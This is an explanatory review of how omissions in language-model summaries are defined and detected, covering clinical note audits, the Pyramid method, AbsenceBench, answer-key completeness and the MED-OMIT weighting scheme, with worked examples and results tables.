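# Detecting omissions in summaries written by language models

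## What counts as an omission

*Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998), a position paper written when most such systems copied out key sentences, describes summarising as reducing a source text to what is important in it, by selecting some of its content or generalising over it. Large language models now summarise medical consultations, hospital records, meetings and news. Their summaries can contain statements that the source does not support. They can also leave out something the reader needed, even when every statement in them is true.

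The *source* is the document, dialogue or log that a summary condenses. A *key fact* is one short, checkable statement that the source establishes and that a reader may expect the summary to include. An *omission* is a key fact that the summary should include, given its purpose, but does not. A *commission error* is something in the summary that the source does not support, whether the writer added it or altered it; this is often called a hallucination in the literature. *Coverage* is the share of key facts that the summary includes, with facts either counted equally or weighted by importance.

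Two further terms describe how well a detector (a program, a model or a person looking for omissions) performs. The *detection rate* is the share of summaries with an omission that the detector flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of summaries without an omission that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written clinical notes, accept a false-alarm rate of up to 10% as usable. Suppose that 100 summaries out of 1,000 have an omission, and that a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate catches 60% of them. It flags 60 summaries with an omission and 90 without one, so three in five flags are false alarms.

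### Missing for whom, and at what length

The definition of an omission is difficult to apply because it depends on what a summary should include. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing fact is not necessarily an omission. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, a paper on a detector for hospital summaries, give the example of a line in a patient's notes: "All other systems reviewed and are negative." The doctor's summary leaves this line out, and probably no reader would object.

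Sparck Jones thought the general-purpose summary was an illusion. In her view, what belongs in a summary depends on who will use it, in what situation and for what purpose. A reader may use a summary to find the source, preview it, remember it or replace it. A synopsis that previews a lecture course can focus on the course's objectives and say less about other content. Some summaries are partial by design, such as one that covers only the observations in an astronomy paper or only the plot of a novel.

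Her worked example is a service that summarizes book reviews for public librarians, who must decide what to buy and may never see the review itself. She argued that such a summary should be tested by whether librarians who read it buy the same books they would have bought after reading the review. A missing fact is then an omission if its absence changes the decision. She granted that this test is demanding, because it needs many independent decisions and book prices make the results harder to interpret. A list of key facts is an easier substitute, but its quality depends on how well someone has guessed what the reader will do.

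Whether missing information counts as an omission depends on the summary's length as much as its purpose. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), thirteen models from 2023 and 2024 summarized documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers tracked which questions could be answered from each summary. For abstracts of medical trials, the topic of the study and the condition under treatment appeared even in ten-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. It would be odd to count a missing significance test as an omission in a ten-word summary, but it is fair to do so in a 200-word summary, at least if the reader is a doctor. All three physicians who rated the questions gave the significant statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, while a score derived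 from the models' summaries came to 2.5 on the same scale.

Experts sometimes disagree with each other about what a summary should include. Five astrophysicists in the same experiment rated how important it was for a summary to place a study in its broader field. Two gave it the lowest mark because an expert would fill in the context themselves, while another gave it 4 out of 5. Across all the astrophysics questions, the average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.16, compared with 0.46 for the medical trials and 0.60 for meeting transcripts. The models in that experiment are now old, but these figures describe human ratings. When experts disagree this much, what counts as an omission is not settled until someone specifies which expert the summary is for.

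Researchers define omissions in different ways. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) count anything that a human-written reference summary contains and the model's summary lacks. This definition is simple to apply, but any lapse by the reference's writer becomes part of the standard. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes against the transcripts of the consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Lin and colleagues instead train a model on thousands of past hospital summaries to predict whether a clinician would have included a given sentence. Fox and colleagues check whether the note includes the facts established in the transcript. They acknowledge that this is stricter than good clinical practice, because a concise note may properly leave some of those facts out. Omission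 rates measured under different definitions are therefore not comparable.

### What survives of the missing fact

The plainest omission is a fact that the summary leaves out entirely. In a February 2026 blog post, *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter gives the example of a patient who tells the doctor that he feels hot all the time. If the summary of the consultation doesn't mention this, a later reader has no way to suspect that it is missing, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

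Summaries often include part of a detail and omit the rest. Zou and colleagues print a chat in which two friends, Adam and Karen, worry that a third, May, is depressed. Karen offers to ask a friend of hers, a psychologist, for advice. In the model's summary, Karen calls "her friend for advice", which omits the reason for choosing that friend. A check that compared whole utterances would miss this omission, because Karen's line about her friend overlaps with both the reference summary and the model's summary. Zou and colleagues therefore go on to compare the overlapping words, and "psychologist" appears in the overlap with the reference summary but not in the overlap with the model's.

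Lin and colleagues instead label each source sentence 0 if its content is absent from the summary, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 2 if the summary states it directly. Their detector reports only the sentences labelled 0. In their example, the notes record a patient with chronic bronchiectasis (a lung disease) and three days of worsening breathlessness. The summary mentions a flare of the disease but gives no duration. The sentence is labelled 1, so the detector doesn't report the missing duration. It should if the duration would change what the next doctor does, but the labels don't measure that.

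A fact can also be missing from the place where a reader would look for it but still appear elsewhere. Clinical notes often contain the same fact more than once. Of 1,791 candidate facts that Fox and colleagues located in their corrected notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. This made it hard to build test notes with a fact wholly missing. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still there or because the note no longer read naturally. In one case, a finding is missing from the physical examination section but still appears further down, in the doctor's overall impression.

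Whether this last case is an omission is debatable. The summary still contains the fact, so under a strict definition of coverage nothing is omitted, but a colleague who reads only the examination section will miss it. Fox and colleagues count such cases as omissions and grade them separately from complete removals and from removals that leave a fragment. That seems right for a document that people consult by section, but much less clearly right for a single paragraph that people read from start to finish.

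A dropped qualifier does a different sort of damage, because it changes the meaning of the words that remain. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults under fifty, and the summary reads "The drug lowers blood pressure." Peters and Chin‐Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe this risk in models' summaries of science: once the details that limit a conclusion are gone, the conclusion reads as broader than the study warrants. Doubt can go missing in the same way. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the reference note. (Clinicians wrote those notes, so the fault is not peculiar to machines.)

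Dropping a qualifier is an omission, but the sentence left without it may well also be a commission error, since the source does not support the broader claim. A strict check of each sentence against the source can catch the unsupported claim, but some misleading selections pass that check. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) finds that summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source can still mislead, for instance when the selection is one-sided or when a copied sentence has lost the surrounding text it relied on. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines the same problem in news previews that leave out essential background.

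A similar distinction in securities law decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored, among other things, a fuel oil with a sulfur content of nearly 3%, and its public offering documents did not discuss a new international rule that would cap sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%. Investors sued after the share price fell by 41%. The court held unanimously that the securities-fraud provision at issue covers half-truths, meaning true statements that lack critical qualifying information, but not pure omissions, where a company stays silent. To apply the provision, a judge must first identify a statement that the silence made misleading. Readers of a summary have less reason to excuse pure omissions, because they asked for the important content. The same practical difference still applies, since someone checking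 a summary can examine a sentence that lost its qualifier but has no sentence to examine when a fact is missing entirely.

### A small example

Take an invented hospital stay with five key facts, and suppose that someone has weighted them from 3 (most important) to 1.

| Key fact | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient is allergic to penicillin | 3 | carries it | carries it |
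| 2. She needs a blood test within a week | 3 | – | carries it |
| 3. Her dose of blood-pressure medicine has doubled | 2 | carries it | – |
| 4. She arrived through the emergency department | 1 | carries it | – |
| 5. She stayed four nights | 1 | – | – |

Everything in both summaries is true, so a check for commission errors finds none in either. Unweighted coverage is the number of listed facts a summary includes divided by the number on the list, which is 3/5 for A and 2/5 for B. Weighted coverage is the weight of the included facts divided by the total weight of the list, which here is 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10. The included weight is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for A and 3 + 3 = 6 for B, so both score 6/10.

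A has the better unweighted score even though it omits the blood test, one of the two most important items on the list. The weighted scores are tied because A's omissions (the blood test and length of stay) have a total weight of 4, as do B's (the dose, route of arrival and length of stay). A lacks what the family doctor needs to arrange the test, and B lacks what the pharmacist needs to fill the next prescription, but the tied scores don't reflect this difference. A person would need to know which facts are missing to repair either summary, and neither score provides that information.

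A small change in the weights would also break the tie. If the weight of the blood test rises from 3 to 4, A's score falls to 6/11 and B's rises to 7/11. Both scores also ignore length. If each fact takes up about the same space, B has the highest score possible for its length, because no two facts weigh more than 6 together. A has room for three facts, and the best three weigh 8, but the three it includes weigh only 6.

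### Why translation is easier to check

Deciding what should be included is much easier in translation, where nearly everything in the source ought to reach the target text. The source itself serves as the list of key facts, and nobody has to weight them. Reiter notes that checking for omissions is part of the protocol in MQM, a scheme for classifying translation errors. Ulatus' *Omission*, a translation agency's rule for its checkers, treats a missing character, word, phrase or sentence as equally critical, and exempts only repeated or redundant material that the translator cut on purpose. A summary that followed this rule would be about as long as the source. As Reiter points out, unimportant content can make a summary less useful, so the checker first has to know what matters to its reader, and that takes knowledge of the field.

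Reiter suspects this extra difficulty is one reason researchers have neglected omissions. As a rough gauge, he searched the papers of two large conferences on language processing for the words "hallucination" and "omission". For ACL 2025 he found 96 papers for "hallucination" and none for "omission", and for EMNLP 2025 he found 64 and one. An archive of the field's papers from early 2024 had shown a smaller imbalance, with about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission.

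This was a quick keyword search by one person, and Reiter does not say whether it covered titles, abstracts or full texts. It would also have missed work that uses other terms. Zou and colleagues note that some earlier papers call omissions "missing information", and others may discuss them under coverage or content selection. Including synonyms would narrow the 160-to-one gap in papers, but probably not close it. The gap does not reflect how often the two errors occur, at least in medicine. One clinical audit that Lin and colleagues cite found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written chart summaries.

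## Why a missing fact is harder to find than a false one

A reviewer who suspects that a statement in a summary is false can check the source for support. If they find none, they still have a specific sentence to ask the writer about.

Checking for completeness starts from the source instead. The reviewer has to work out what facts the source establishes, decide which of them the reader needs, and look for each one in the summary. In the hospital example above, Summary A omits the blood test, and nothing in its three statements hints at one. A reviewer finds the gap only by noticing the instruction for the test in the hospital record and judging that the family doctor needs it.

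### Why nobody can certify completeness cheaply

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difference. The paper studies answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that language models now write for tests and for training other models, but its argument applies to any list that someone has to check. Let V be the set of all candidates, S\* the set of candidates that belong on the list, and Ŝ the list as written. An over-inclusion is an entry in Ŝ that is not in S\*, and an omission is a member of S\* that is not in Ŝ.

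Now suppose the reviewer can ask an adviser who always answers correctly whether a candidate belongs on the list. The reviewer has to name each candidate, has fewer questions than there are candidates outside the list, and doesn't know how many entries the full list should have. Chen and colleagues show that one question is enough to expose any wrongly included entry, but that the reviewer can't confirm that nothing is missing.

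Suppose there are seven possible statements about a patient, A to G, and a summary should include each one that the record supports and the next doctor needs. The summary contains A, B and C. A reviewer can find any false statement by checking those three against the record, but to find an omission, the reviewer has to think of D, E, F and G without seeing them in the summary, then decide whether the record supports each one and whether the next doctor needs it.

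Three questions are enough to check every entry in the summary. If C is false, for example, the reviewer finds out by asking about C. Suppose the reviewer asks about D, E and F instead, and the adviser answers "no" each time. The summary is complete if S\* is {A, B, C}, but omits G if S\* is {A, B, C, G}. The reviewer can't tell which is true, because the adviser would give the same three answers in both cases. Any three questions leave at least one of the four candidates outside the summary unchecked, and that candidate might belong to S\*. The reviewer would need a fourth question to find out. If the reviewer knew that the full list has four entries, they would know at once that a list of three is incomplete, but they would still have to find the missing entry.

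Chen and colleagues state explicitly that their result rules out certifying that a summary is complete, but not noticing an omission. A reviewer who happens to ask about G first, for example, finds the omission immediately. The argument applies to people as much as to models.

Any fact missing from a summary is still in the source, so a reviewer with enough time can go through a two-page consultation and check whether the summary includes each fact. For summaries, then, the argument is mostly about the reviewer's time, since going through the whole source is the work the summary was supposed to save. The perfect adviser is the less realistic assumption, since even experts disagree about what a summary should include.

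### Planted errors in answer keys

Chen and colleagues also measured how well models find the two kinds of error. They used 240 answer keys, each listing the words that can express a given meaning according to WordNet, a database of English synonyms. They gave the reviewing model three versions of each key: one intact, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. The model had to name any words that should be removed or added. The first reviewers were three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024.

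| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Ratio | Unneeded additions per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 7.1 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 5.8 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 2.3 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The largest model restored more, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to each key that had nothing missing. At least some of its improvement probably comes from guessing more.

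GPT-5.1, a stronger model from late 2025, took a version of the test with no fuzzy synonyms. It was given 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to list every word satisfying the rule. It could find a missing word just by checking the 15 words against the rule and the key. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the planted wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the intact keys and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words (95% interval 22 to 40) and 9 for missing words (−1 to 20). The second interval includes zero, so on this measure GPT-5.1's success with omissions is indistinguishable from its general tendency to add words.

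On the WordNet keys, the same subtraction gives 0.20 for wrong words and −0.27 for missing ones. I don't think the negative figure means worse than guessing.

Any addition to a key that needed none counts as a false alarm, while a success has to name a word that the experimenters removed, which a random English word would almost never do. WordNet also lacks some synonyms, so some of the "false" additions are correct. GPT-5.1 restored 57% of the missing words, but it is difficult to rely on because it also proposed additions to 84% of the keys that needed none.

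These results come from single models working without help. Chen and colleagues did not try using several reviewers together, giving the reviewer a checklist of categories, or telling it how many entries to expect, and they acknowledge that such help could narrow the gap.

If a review only deletes wrong entries from a list, each round makes the list more accurate without improving its coverage. Coverage can even fall if the reviewer deletes a correct entry by mistake. A fact-check that only removes unsupported sentences from a summary has the same limitation.

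Chen and colleagues report this pattern in a school-assessment system they ran, where models drafted answer keys and then criticised them. Over successive rounds, the keys contained fewer wrong entries but more omissions. A commercial grader attributed 316 errors in the keys to omissions and 33 to wrong entries. But when the grader reassessed items of this type that it had marked as failed, it confirmed only a quarter of its verdicts, so the ten-to-one ratio is a rough indication at best.

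### What an incomplete key costs in training

Developers also use answer keys to train models. A program rewards the model whenever its answer is on the key, so the model gets no reward for a right answer that the key omits.

To measure how much missing answers harm training, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write answer keys for 2,400 WordNet questions. The keys contained about half of the right answers, and 2,157 keys lacked at least one. The researchers then trained one copy of a smaller model on these keys and another on WordNet's own lists. The first copy gave an answer on WordNet's list 72.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the second.

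Omissions account for only part of this 18.5-point difference, because the model-written keys also contained wrong words. When these keys were used to grade the untrained model, about a quarter of the answers they rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard, while only about 11% of the model's correct answers went unrewarded. The comparison also favours the second copy, since WordNet supplied both its training rewards and its final marks.

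A second experiment avoided the problem of disputed synonyms. The model had to give a whole number that satisfied a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. The model-written keys contained 93% of the right answers, and training on them lowered the score by 1.9 points (95.3% against 97.2%). The score was lower in all six pairs of training runs. This estimate is cleaner, but the keys for this task were already nearly complete. In both experiments, nothing in the training process could reveal the loss, because the faulty key was the only standard of correctness.

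### When reasoning closes the gap

Finding an omission depends partly on being able to list what should be there, and Chen and colleagues tested that ability separately. They showed models 15 words and a rule, then either asked for all the words that satisfied the rule or asked about each word in turn. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of right entries that the model found with the share of its entries that were right:

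F1 = 2 × |Ŝ ∩ S\*| / (|Ŝ| + |S\*|)

If the right set is {A, B, C, G} and the model lists {A, B, C}, its score is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or about 0.86.

Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.48 when it listed the words and 0.77 when it judged them one at a time. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 on listing and 0.93 on judging. With reasoning, its listing score rose to 0.98, and the remaining gap between the two tasks, 0.008, was too small to distinguish from zero. Reasoning raised the listing score of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, from 0.88 to 0.96, which left a gap of 0.035. Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model apply the rule to each word before it answers. Asking for the rule as a short program also works. Even the smallest Qwen model, which scored 0.26 when it listed the words, scored 0.999 when it wrote a program to select them.

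Reasoning helped less reliably when there was no simple rule to apply. In another experiment, models wrote tests for computer programs from a description of what each program should do. A good set of tests accepts every correct program and rejects the faulty ones. With reasoning on, the gap between judging programs and writing tests fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.1 it rose from 0.31 to 0.44, but given the large uncertainty, this shows only that the gap did not shrink.

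Summaries seem closer to the second case, because no short rule identifies the important facts in a hospital stay. These experiments also measured how well models write a list, so they don't show how much a model would benefit from reasoning when it reviews a list someone else wrote.

Asking the same model repeatedly did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues pooled ten attempts from each Qwen model and had that model filter the pool. On average, the pools contained at most 55% of the right answers, and the filtered lists were not consistently better than a single attempt.

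### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a much simpler form of the problem. In each item, a model receives an original document and a copy with some lines deleted, and has to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 items cover poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to computer code). About 10% of the lines are missing, and the two versions together average about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments).

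Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them with and without reasoning. The table shows selected F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
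| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

No model scored above 40 on pull requests. Reasoning added 7.6 points to Gemini-2.5-flash's average and 2.7 to Claude-3.7-Sonnet's, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per item.

Fu and colleagues tested three models on finding lines that had been added to the poems and pull requests instead of deleted. All three scored about 99.5 on poems, compared with 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 for deletions. On pull requests they scored between 86 and 97, compared with 29 to 36 for deletions. The average difference across both types of document was 56.9 points.

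That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between insertions and omissions. The added lines were about Harry Potter characters, and the prompt told the model so, which means a model could pick them out by topic without comparing the two versions. Lines by the same poet would have made a fairer control. Chen and colleagues' WordNet test came closer to this, because its planted words were related in meaning to the right answers.

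The same three models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least on poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues varied the deletion rate from 0 to 50% and suggest that long runs of missing lines are easier to find because a model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that was not deleted. Some of the effect may come from the scoring. A model that listed every original line as missing would score 18 if 10% were missing and 67 if half were. If the pattern holds for summaries, a summary with one omission would be harder to check than one with many.

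All these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how well models released in 2026 would do. The project page for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists 14 tested models, with Gemini-2.5-flash scoring highest at 71.2.

### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how language models process text. Most are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model compares a query, which represents the information to retrieve, with the keys, which are lists of numbers attached to each token available to it. It then draws most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, so the copy has no key at that point for a query to match.

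Fu and colleagues tested the attention explanation by marking each gap with a placeholder. When the placeholder was the words "missing line", the three models' average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3, from 35.5 to 52.1 and from 40.2 to 62.1. Fox and colleagues write that this confirmed the explanation, but Fu and colleagues call it an initial hypothesis, which describes the evidence better.

A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also marks where the gap is, which would help a person comparing two copies of a long poem too. A row of underscores raised scores by about 13 points on average, compared with 18 for the words "missing line". Both put tokens in the gap, so the meaning of the marker seems to matter as well.

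The attention explanation also has to account for the large differences between tasks. Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored 96.0 on number sequences and 40.0 on pull requests, although its architecture was the same for both. Some of the sequences rise or fall in regular steps, so a missing number can be visible from the copy alone, but that does not explain how Gemini-2.5-flash scored 87.3 on poems. If Gemini-2.5-flash is a transformer, as the explanation assumes, attention does not prevent a model from finding most deleted lines. A model can attend to the deleted line in the original and check whether the copy contains a match.

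Attention may still make the task harder. A model may need to run a separate comparison for every line, and nothing in the copy prompts it to check for the missing one. But the placeholder experiment can't distinguish an effect of attention from the ordinary difficulty of making many comparisons without skipping any. Better evidence would come from examining a model's internal computations while it misses a line, or from running the benchmark on models that don't use attention.

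Placeholders that mark gaps are no use to someone checking a real summary because, as Fox and colleagues point out, the checker would have to know where a gap was before marking it.

### Why summaries are harder than poems

A short program could solve AbsenceBench by searching the copy for each line of the original. The surviving lines keep their exact wording, and every missing line counts as an error, so the program doesn't need information about what the lines mean or which ones matter.

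Comparing a summary with its source line by line doesn't reliably reveal omissions, because summaries reword and rearrange the source. Suppose a hospital record contains the line "Recheck potassium in 5 to 7 days" and the summary has "Follow-up blood tests next week". A line-by-line comparison finds no match, although the summary includes most of the instruction. The checker has to recognise the paraphrase, notice that it no longer specifies potassium, and decide whether the family doctor needs that detail. A summary may also combine several lines into one sentence or move a fact to another section, so the checker can't rely on the order of the source.

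A summary is also supposed to leave out most of its source, so a checker that finds a missing fact still has to decide whether its absence matters. AbsenceBench doesn't test this step, because its task is only to find the missing lines.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only the deletion of exact text, not omissions such as a missing step in an argument or missing evidence. They add that solving it would not show that a model can handle omissions in general. Even the best scores on poems and number sequences are therefore weak evidence that a model can find what is missing from a summary.

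## How to list what a summary should contain

Once someone has listed the facts a summary should include, they can find omissions by checking whether each fact appears in it. Writing the list requires deciding which facts the source establishes and how much each one matters to the reader. The oldest methods make both decisions at once by using summaries that people have already written.

### Letting several writers vote

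In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people each summarise the same source. An annotator splits their summaries into key facts, called *content units*, and groups those that say the same thing in different words. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that include it, so with four writers the weights range from 1 to 4. *The Pyramid Method*, a later journal article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, presents the weights as a measure of how much people differ in what they select. The three researchers wanted a score that could rate two summaries with different content as equally good.

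The score is the total weight of the facts a summary includes, divided by the highest total possible for the same number of facts.

Suppose five facts have weights of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and a summary includes the facts weighted 4 and 2, for a total of 6. The highest possible total for two facts is 4 + 3 = 7, using either of the facts weighted 3, so the summary's score is 6/7, or about 0.86.

A short summary can do well on this score despite its omissions, because it is compared only with other short summaries. A summary that includes only the fact weighted 4 scores 4/4, although it leaves out four of the five facts. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing every summary with the best total for a fixed number of facts. If that number is three, the best total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, and the two summaries score 0.6 and 0.4.

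The weights also depend on who happened to write the references. A fact that no writer included isn't on the list, so its absence from a summary can't count as an omission. If each writer independently has a 50% chance of including a fact, four writers will all miss it about 6% of the time, while a single writer will miss it 50% of the time. If the chance is 25%, those figures rise to 32% and 75%.

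### Smaller units

It can also be hard to decide whether a summary includes a fact when it includes only part of it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) tried to make this easier by splitting facts into smaller ones, called *atomic content units*. For each sentence of a reference summary, an annotator writes one unit for the main point and another for each additional detail, repeating only as much of the main point as the detail needs. "The council approved a £2 million flood barrier on Monday" would give three units: the council approved a flood barrier, the barrier costs £2 million, and the approval came on Monday. A summary that mentions only that the council approved a flood barrier matches one of the three. If the whole sentence were a single unit, two annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the summary matched it.

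Liu and colleagues wrote all the units themselves and paid online workers to check which ones appeared in summaries from 28 systems. Their benchmark, RoSE, contains about 22,000 scored summaries of 2,500 news articles and chats. A summary's score is the share of these units it contains, with each unit counting equally.

The workers' agreement was about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two earlier collections had reached 0.66 and 0.49. Smaller units can't explain the whole gain, since the collection that reached 0.66 already used fine-grained units. The same pool of workers also rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, which allows a better comparison. Their agreement on those ratings was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the question, so checking one small fact at a time seems to make people much more consistent.

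But the workers' agreement was about whether a summary contained a given unit. They didn't choose which units belonged on the list, which depended on a single reference summary per document. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and the lack of weights.

GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, matched 27% of the units, while a smaller specialised system called BRIO matched 43%. But when workers instead read the source article and rated how well each summary covered it, they scored GPT-3 higher, at 3.76 to BRIO's 3.49, and gave the human-written references the lowest score, 2.94.

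Liu and colleagues also asked workers to rate the summaries without seeing the article. Across twelve systems, these ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings made with the article, which had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length. Someone who hasn't seen the article can't know what a summary leaves out, so ratings that barely change when workers can see the article are probably a poor measure of omissions. In this experiment, neither the single reference nor the workers' overall impression is a safe guide to what the summaries should have contained.

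Later work has built on these units. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) describes models trained on RoSE to write and match the units, and *PreSumm* (2025) uses RoSE's scores as the correct answers for a model that predicts how well systems will summarise a document. Machine-written lists also need checking, because they can omit key facts. Human graders in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) marked such lists on whether the units were concise sentences, whether they captured all the facts in the summary, and whether they contained anything the summary didn't support.

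### Are the references complete?

A list copied from reference summaries is only as complete as the references. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes and found material discrepancies in all of them, which suggests that references for medical consultations are far from complete. The 53 notes from PriMock57, a public collection of mock consultations, had a mean of 10.7 material discrepancies each, and the 45 from ACI-Bench, a similar collection, had a mean of 7.1. The PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies of all grades. Of these, 56% were missing facts, and Fox and colleagues graded 345, about a third, as critical.

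If a reference note leaves out a drug allergy, comparing a model's note against it will neither penalize the model for the same omission nor give it credit for including the allergy. The omission labels of Zou and colleagues have the same weakness. Using several references, as the Pyramid method does, helps only if their writers miss different facts.

Clinicians may have left out many of the missing facts on purpose, but that can't explain the outright errors or the notes that record a doctor's guess as a certainty. The averages are also more informative than the figure of 98 out of 98, because one discrepancy is enough to count even a long note as faulty.

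### Building the list from the source

Fox and colleagues therefore extracted a *fact sheet* from the transcript of each consultation, used three models to critique it, and then repaired the clinician's note with it. Even after repair, 17 of the 98 notes failed the strictest remaining check.

To estimate how much this process misses, they ran it on 30 consultations that they had written themselves, each with its own list of facts. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, or 99.4%. That figure excludes three of the 30 runs, which failed the critics' review, and scripted consultations may state their facts more plainly than real ones do. Still, the test is a sensible response to the argument by Chen and colleagues that nobody can certify a list as complete with little effort. It estimates how many facts the process usually misses, although it can't certify the list for a new consultation.

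The extracted sheets were also too long. They had more entries than the lists people wrote by hand, and every unimportant entry can cause a false alarm. Fox and colleagues divided the entries into core and contextual ones and built their tests from the core entries only. Even then, the sheets averaged between 24.8 and 32.6 core facts, depending on the group of consultations, compared with 24.1 on the handwritten lists. Extraction seems to be good at finding what the transcript establishes but less good at leaving out facts that a person would omit.

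### Weighting a fact by its effect on a diagnosis

When the list is drawn from the source, its facts can't be weighted by how many writers included them in their summaries. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) instead weights each fact by how much it would affect a doctor's diagnosis. It tests this on the section of a medical note that records the patient's own account, including symptoms, history, medication and allergies. Doctors often use this section to draw up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions the patient might have.

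A language model carries out every step. It first reads the conversation and produces a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions, then lists the facts in the conversation and identifies those that the summary omits. The rule is strict, so a patient's "severe pain" counts as omitted if the summary has only "pain". The model then grades each fact by its importance to the differential diagnosis. The penalty is 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

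These grades favour the most likely diagnoses, so a second score gives weight to facts that point to unlikely ones. The model collects the facts that support or count against each condition and groups those that reflect the same underlying process. A fact in a group of |S| facts scores 1/|S|. If fever, headache and chills all indicate inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor could infer inflammation from the other two. If the only fact that points to a *Listeria* infection is that the patient ate iceberg lettuce, that fact scores 1, even if the infection is unlikely.

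The penalty for an omitted fact f is the larger of its importance score i and its highest uniqueness score u, and the summary's total is the sum over all omitted facts:

total = Σ max(i_f, u_f)

One published example is Stephanie, a 49-year-old with fatigue, dizziness and low haemoglobin. GPT-4's summary omitted the low haemoglobin (1 point), her "slightly reduced heart function" (0.5), and a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the fact that she had no trouble breathing (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8. The haemoglobin is a serious omission, since it was the reason for the visit. The heart function probably isn't an omission, because the doctor uses that phrase as another name for her congestive heart failure, which the summary mentions.

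Schumacher and colleagues applied the method to 118 test conversations from ACI-Bench, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. They cut off each conversation before the examination and diagnosis. The table shows the results for eight summarising models from 2023 and 2024. The last column is the mean weight divided by the mean number of omissions.

| Summariser | Omissions per summary | Total weight | Weight per omission |
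|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.72 | 2.41 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.61 | 3.63 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.97 | 3.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.77 | 4.44 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.15 | 4.60 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.79 | 5.03 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.82 | 6.45 | 0.66 |

A plain count of omitted facts ranks the eight models in the same order as the weighted count, because the models that omitted more facts didn't omit facts that were more important on average, at least as GPT-4 graded them. GPT-4's first place is also somewhat suspect, because it graded its own summaries.

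The method measured something the usual automatic scores don't. ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and BERTScore, which compares meanings numerically, did not correlate significantly with the omission scores of GPT-4's summaries. For GPT-3.5's summaries, the correlations were weak, mostly between −0.2 and −0.35.

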